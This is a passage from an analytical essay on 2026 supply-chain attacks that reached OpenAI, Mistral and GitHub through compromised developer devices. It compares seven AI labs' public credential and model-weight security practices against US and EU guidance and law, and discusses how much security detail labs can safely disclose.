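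OpenAI doesn't say whether the malware copied the certificates. It says the attackers took credentials from the repositories and nothing else. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* also describes credentials taken from the devices. A developer's device usually holds logins for many systems besides the code, so OpenAI would have more credentials to replace if SecurityWeek's account is right. OpenAI's response covered both cases, because it revoked the employees' sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories.

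OpenAI's response was quick in the parts that the public record lets us judge. It isolated the devices, temporarily restricted code deployment, hired an outside forensics firm and published its account on 13 May, two days after the attack. It also checked everything Apple had notarised with the old credentials and found no unexpected software. It gave Mac users until 12 June to update before it fully revoked the certificate. It didn't publish how many hours it took to replace the other credentials, which an assessor would want to know.

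On the checklist, OpenAI would score well for its disclosure and response in May, but poorly for its rollout and for how much ordinary employee accounts could access. Outsiders can make this assessment only because OpenAI admitted that the rollout was incomplete. A ranking that counted admitted failures against labs would put those that publish nothing at the top.

### Mistral's advisory and the repositories for sale

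The same malware reached Mistral, the French AI lab, where the public record is thinner and less consistent. Mistral (2026) reported in a security advisory that attackers had published nine malicious versions of its npm packages and one of its Python package overnight on 11 and 12 May. The Python version stole credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it. The npm versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, finding that a developer's device was involved and that its "global infrastructure" was unaffected.

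That month TeamPCP, the group that researchers blame for the Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack attacks, offered what it described as about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories for $25,000. It claimed that the five gigabytes of data included code for training, fine-tuning and running models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that the post included no downloadable samples and that nobody had verified the claim.

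Mistral then told journalists more than it had put in the advisory. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the company confirmed the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, but said they had not reached its core code, hosted services, user data or research environments. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the compromise was temporary, happened on 12 May and exposed only non-critical repositories. The spokesperson also said the attackers had sent an extract from one repository, containing server code for managing customers, API subscriptions and billing.

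The advisory and the later statements can both be true if "global infrastructure" means the servers that run Mistral's models. But the version of the advisory last updated on 14 May doesn't mention the repositories, so a customer who read only the advisory would have learned just about the malicious packages.

Whether the repositories were critical depends partly on the secrets in them, which Mistral hasn't discussed. If Mistral's repositories held secrets as often as the internal ones that GitGuardian monitors, and the sellers' count is right, about 145 of the 450 would contain at least one. GitGuardian's customers may differ from Mistral, and many of the secrets would no longer work. But even a repository for an abandoned dashboard can contain a working cloud key, so an assessor can infer little about the credentials from a description of the code as "non-critical".

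In a second sale, on 17 September, somebody advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum, and the company denied any new intrusion (Baba Aissa, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, 2026). The code on offer looked a lot like the material from May (Amir, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, 2026). Police in Western Australia had already arrested two Australians, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August and charged them as alleged core members of TeamPCP (Mon Guide Finance, *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP*, 2026). The seller was most likely reselling old copies, which would support Mistral's denial but also mean that the May theft was real and the files are still in circulation.

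An assessor could settle most of the remaining doubt without seeing any code if Mistral showed which credential published the packages, how long that credential had been valid, which repositories the attackers opened, and when each secret in those repositories stopped working.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had a similar breach a week later. CPO Magazine reports that on 19 May GitHub confirmed unauthorised access to its internal repositories and traced it to a developer's use of a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that TeamPCP and Lapsus$ offered the repositories together for $95,000. Public accounts of the breaches at OpenAI, Mistral and GitHub all point to a developer's device or editor as the way in, which an assessor who examined only build jobs would have missed.

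### What seven labs have made public

An outsider can easily check whether a lab's API accepts workload identity in place of a stored key. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes an exchange like the one cloud providers use, available to jobs with an identity from GitHub, a cloud provider or SPIRE. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also supports this method, but only in a beta that OpenAI has to enable.

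Anthropic made workload identity federation generally available on 17 June 2026. *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) says it covers every Claude API endpoint, including the one for managing an organisation, and logs every exchange against a named service account. *Workload Identity Federation* lists GitHub Actions, Kubernetes and SPIFFE among the accepted sources of identity. Google Cloud's APIs have worked this way for longer, as Rajamani explained for Google in *Keyless API authentication*. Microsoft's Azure also accepts its own short-lived identity tokens for AI services.

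These features let a lab's customers and vendors stop storing its keys, but customers can make the same errors in their rules that researchers found in AWS trust policies. OpenAI rejects a value that is only a wildcard but accepts any text followed by one. As documented, this would let a customer accept any subject beginning with `repo:`, which would match tokens from every GitHub repository. Customers should match the full subject, as OpenAI recommends.

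A lab may accept workload identity from customers without using it for its own jobs, and OpenAI and Anthropic both still accept static keys. The share of customer requests that use a static key would be better evidence of adoption, but neither company seems to publish it.

The labs' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities, mention security mostly in general terms. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to model weights. Google DeepMind ties its recommended protection to security levels from the research organisation RAND. Meta's 2025 framework restricts its riskiest models to a small number of experts, and xAI states in its framework that its security should stop a motivated non-state thief. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares published commitments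 of this kind with the measures in the EU's code. Such a comparison can show which commitments are missing, but not whether a lab keeps those it has made.

Microsoft has published some of the few available figures. In a September 2024 progress report on its company-wide security programme, it said it had cut the lifetime of personal access tokens to seven days and moved 85% of the production build pipelines for its commercial cloud to centrally managed templates. These figures are two years old and don't separate out AI work, but an assessor could ask Microsoft for current ones and compare.

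xAI's best-known evidence is a failure. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an employee had leaked a key on GitHub that opened dozens of private models. GitGuardian had warned the employee on 2 March, and the key still worked on 30 April.

| Lab | Own API accepts workload identity | How long its credentials work | Who can publish, sign or reach weights | Vendors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
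| OpenAI | Yes | Planned 32 days from the May attack to full revocation of its Mac certificate | Two employees could open repositories with signing certificates | Investigated the Mercor breach and kept its projects running |
| Anthropic | Yes | No public evidence | Two people must authorise access to weights (2025) | Investigated the Mythos report, with no published outcome |
| Google | Yes, on Google Cloud | No public evidence | No public evidence of a count | No public evidence |
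| Meta | No public evidence | No public evidence | A few experts, for its riskiest models (2025) | Stopped working with Mercor |
| Microsoft | Yes, on Azure | Seven days for personal access tokens (2024) | No public evidence of a count | No public evidence |
| xAI | No public evidence | One leaked key worked for about two months (2025) | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Mistral | No public evidence | No public evidence | A developer's device was involved in malicious releases on npm and PyPI | No public evidence |

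A company marked "No public evidence" may still follow the practice without disclosing it. Labs also revise their frameworks often, so an assessor should read the latest version before relying on that mark. None of the seven labs seems to publish the share of its build jobs that run without stored secrets, the number of identities that can read its model weights, or the result of a revocation drill.

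### What laws and standards require

*Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), by the US security agencies NSA and CISA, is the clearest text on build credentials, but it has no legal force. When one program logs in to another, it recommends avoiding long-term credentials as far as possible and using the "temporary and ephemeral credentials" that cloud providers supply. For people, it recommends phishing-resistant login to obtain temporary keys. It also recommends that a second developer approve every code change, that developers who write code be unable to alter the build system, and that logs record who committed, reviewed and deployed each change.

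Some of that advice is out of date. NSA and CISA suggest blocking traffic to known malicious addresses, but attackers can now change addresses within days. They don't discuss hostile code stealing identity tokens from inside a job, as the TanStack malware did.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, from 2022, is also voluntary unless a contract requires it. It recommends that companies separate and protect their build environments, log access to them, and give suppliers written security requirements. It doesn't mention short-lived credentials. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a lab should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. Its main recommendations are to keep weights on few systems, give few people access to them, and have outsiders test the defences by simulating attacks.

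The binding duties are much broader. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, sets out one way to comply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can choose other ways, and that the European Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

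Signatories commit to multi-factor login, limits on account sharing, a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, and background checks on contractors who could reach those weights. They must check who has access to the weights at least every six months. An attacker used LiteLLM's exposed master key in less time than that, so a six-monthly review could have missed it. A signatory can also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, so it may use short-lived credentials but doesn't have to.

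Signatories also have to say which attackers their security should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state. The code's benchmark for these outsiders is about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the lab. Many of the attackers in 2026 started with a credential stolen through a supplier, which the benchmark doesn't describe. A careful lab would still include this case, because signatories also have to consider insiders and other expected attackers.

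California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer has to report unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

| Text | Force | On access and build credentials | On suppliers | Names short-lived credentials |
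|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and CISA guidance | Advice | Avoid long-term credentials and require two people for code changes | Use trusted sources only | Yes |
| NIST framework | Advice, unless a contract adopts it | Separate, protect and log build environments | Give suppliers written requirements | No |
| RAND report | Advice | Restrict weights to few systems and people | Treat suppliers as a route of attack | Not in its main recommendations |
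| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Provide adequate cybersecurity | Nothing specific | No |
| EU code | Optional, and one way to meet the Act | Check access to weights every six months | Check contractors' backgrounds | No |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on the largest developers | Publish and follow practices for protecting weights | Nothing specific on credentials | No |

So the only text here that clearly names short-lived credentials is not binding. A rule that named them might become outdated quickly, and it would have done little against the TanStack attack, where the credential lasted minutes. But the binding texts also concentrate on model weights, while the attacks on OpenAI and Mistral threatened signing certificates and software packages. Attackers can use those to harm customers without touching a model.

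The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to covering those cases. Since 11 September 2026, it has required companies that sell software in the EU to warn the authorities of a severe security incident affecting a product within 24 hours of learning about it. This duty did not apply to the incidents in May, which happened before it took effect.

### How much a lab should reveal

Labs have good reasons to keep some details private. An attacker could use a list of role names, trust policies and people with access to weights to choose whom to target. Details that look harmless can also help an attacker, as the naming format reportedly did in the Mythos case. If a lab announced that it needs nine days to revoke its credentials, an attacker would know how long a stolen credential was likely to last.

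The EU code addresses this by having signatories report the details to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office. The report describes the signatory's security goal, every security measure and how these meet the goal. It can't contain redactions unless national security law requires them. The signatory generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. SB 53 instead lets developers redact their public frameworks for security reasons if they explain the type of redaction and keep the full text for five years.

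The European Commission was a victim of the Trivy attack. Nothing public suggests that the stolen data included labs' reports, and many had probably not arrived by then. But a regulator that holds security descriptions from most of the leading labs would be an attractive target. It is safer for labs to send it measurements and conclusions, and to let its staff inspect the trust policies and access lists on site.

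The code's commitment to outside review also has a weak point. Signatories commit to independent security reviews if their internal expertise is inadequate, and the lab is the first judge of that. Large labs employ excellent security engineers, so they could reasonably conclude that they don't need an outside review. But expertise isn't the main thing an outsider adds. OpenAI's engineers knew that their rollout was unfinished, and LiteLLM's staff had marked the right key for revocation. An outsider who asked which devices the rollout covered and when the failed login happened would have found both gaps without knowing more than the staff did.

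The lab could reasonably publish the date, scope and method of each outside review, the number of exceptions still open, and the measurements that an attacker couldn't use, which probably include the share of jobs without stored secrets and the share of vendors tested. Only the reviewer would see the rest. That would include the revocation time, which the lab could publish once that time is down to hours. The reviewer also needs the right to publish a disagreement, because a lab that controls the summary can leave out the exceptions.

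Secrecy about an incident is justified for less time, because most of the details stop helping attackers once the stolen credentials no longer work. Grafana Labs published when its attacker first committed code and when staff dealt with the last credential, with no obvious harm. Mistral could do the same for its May incident. It would need to confirm that every secret in the copied repositories no longer works, which is also what its customers most need to know.
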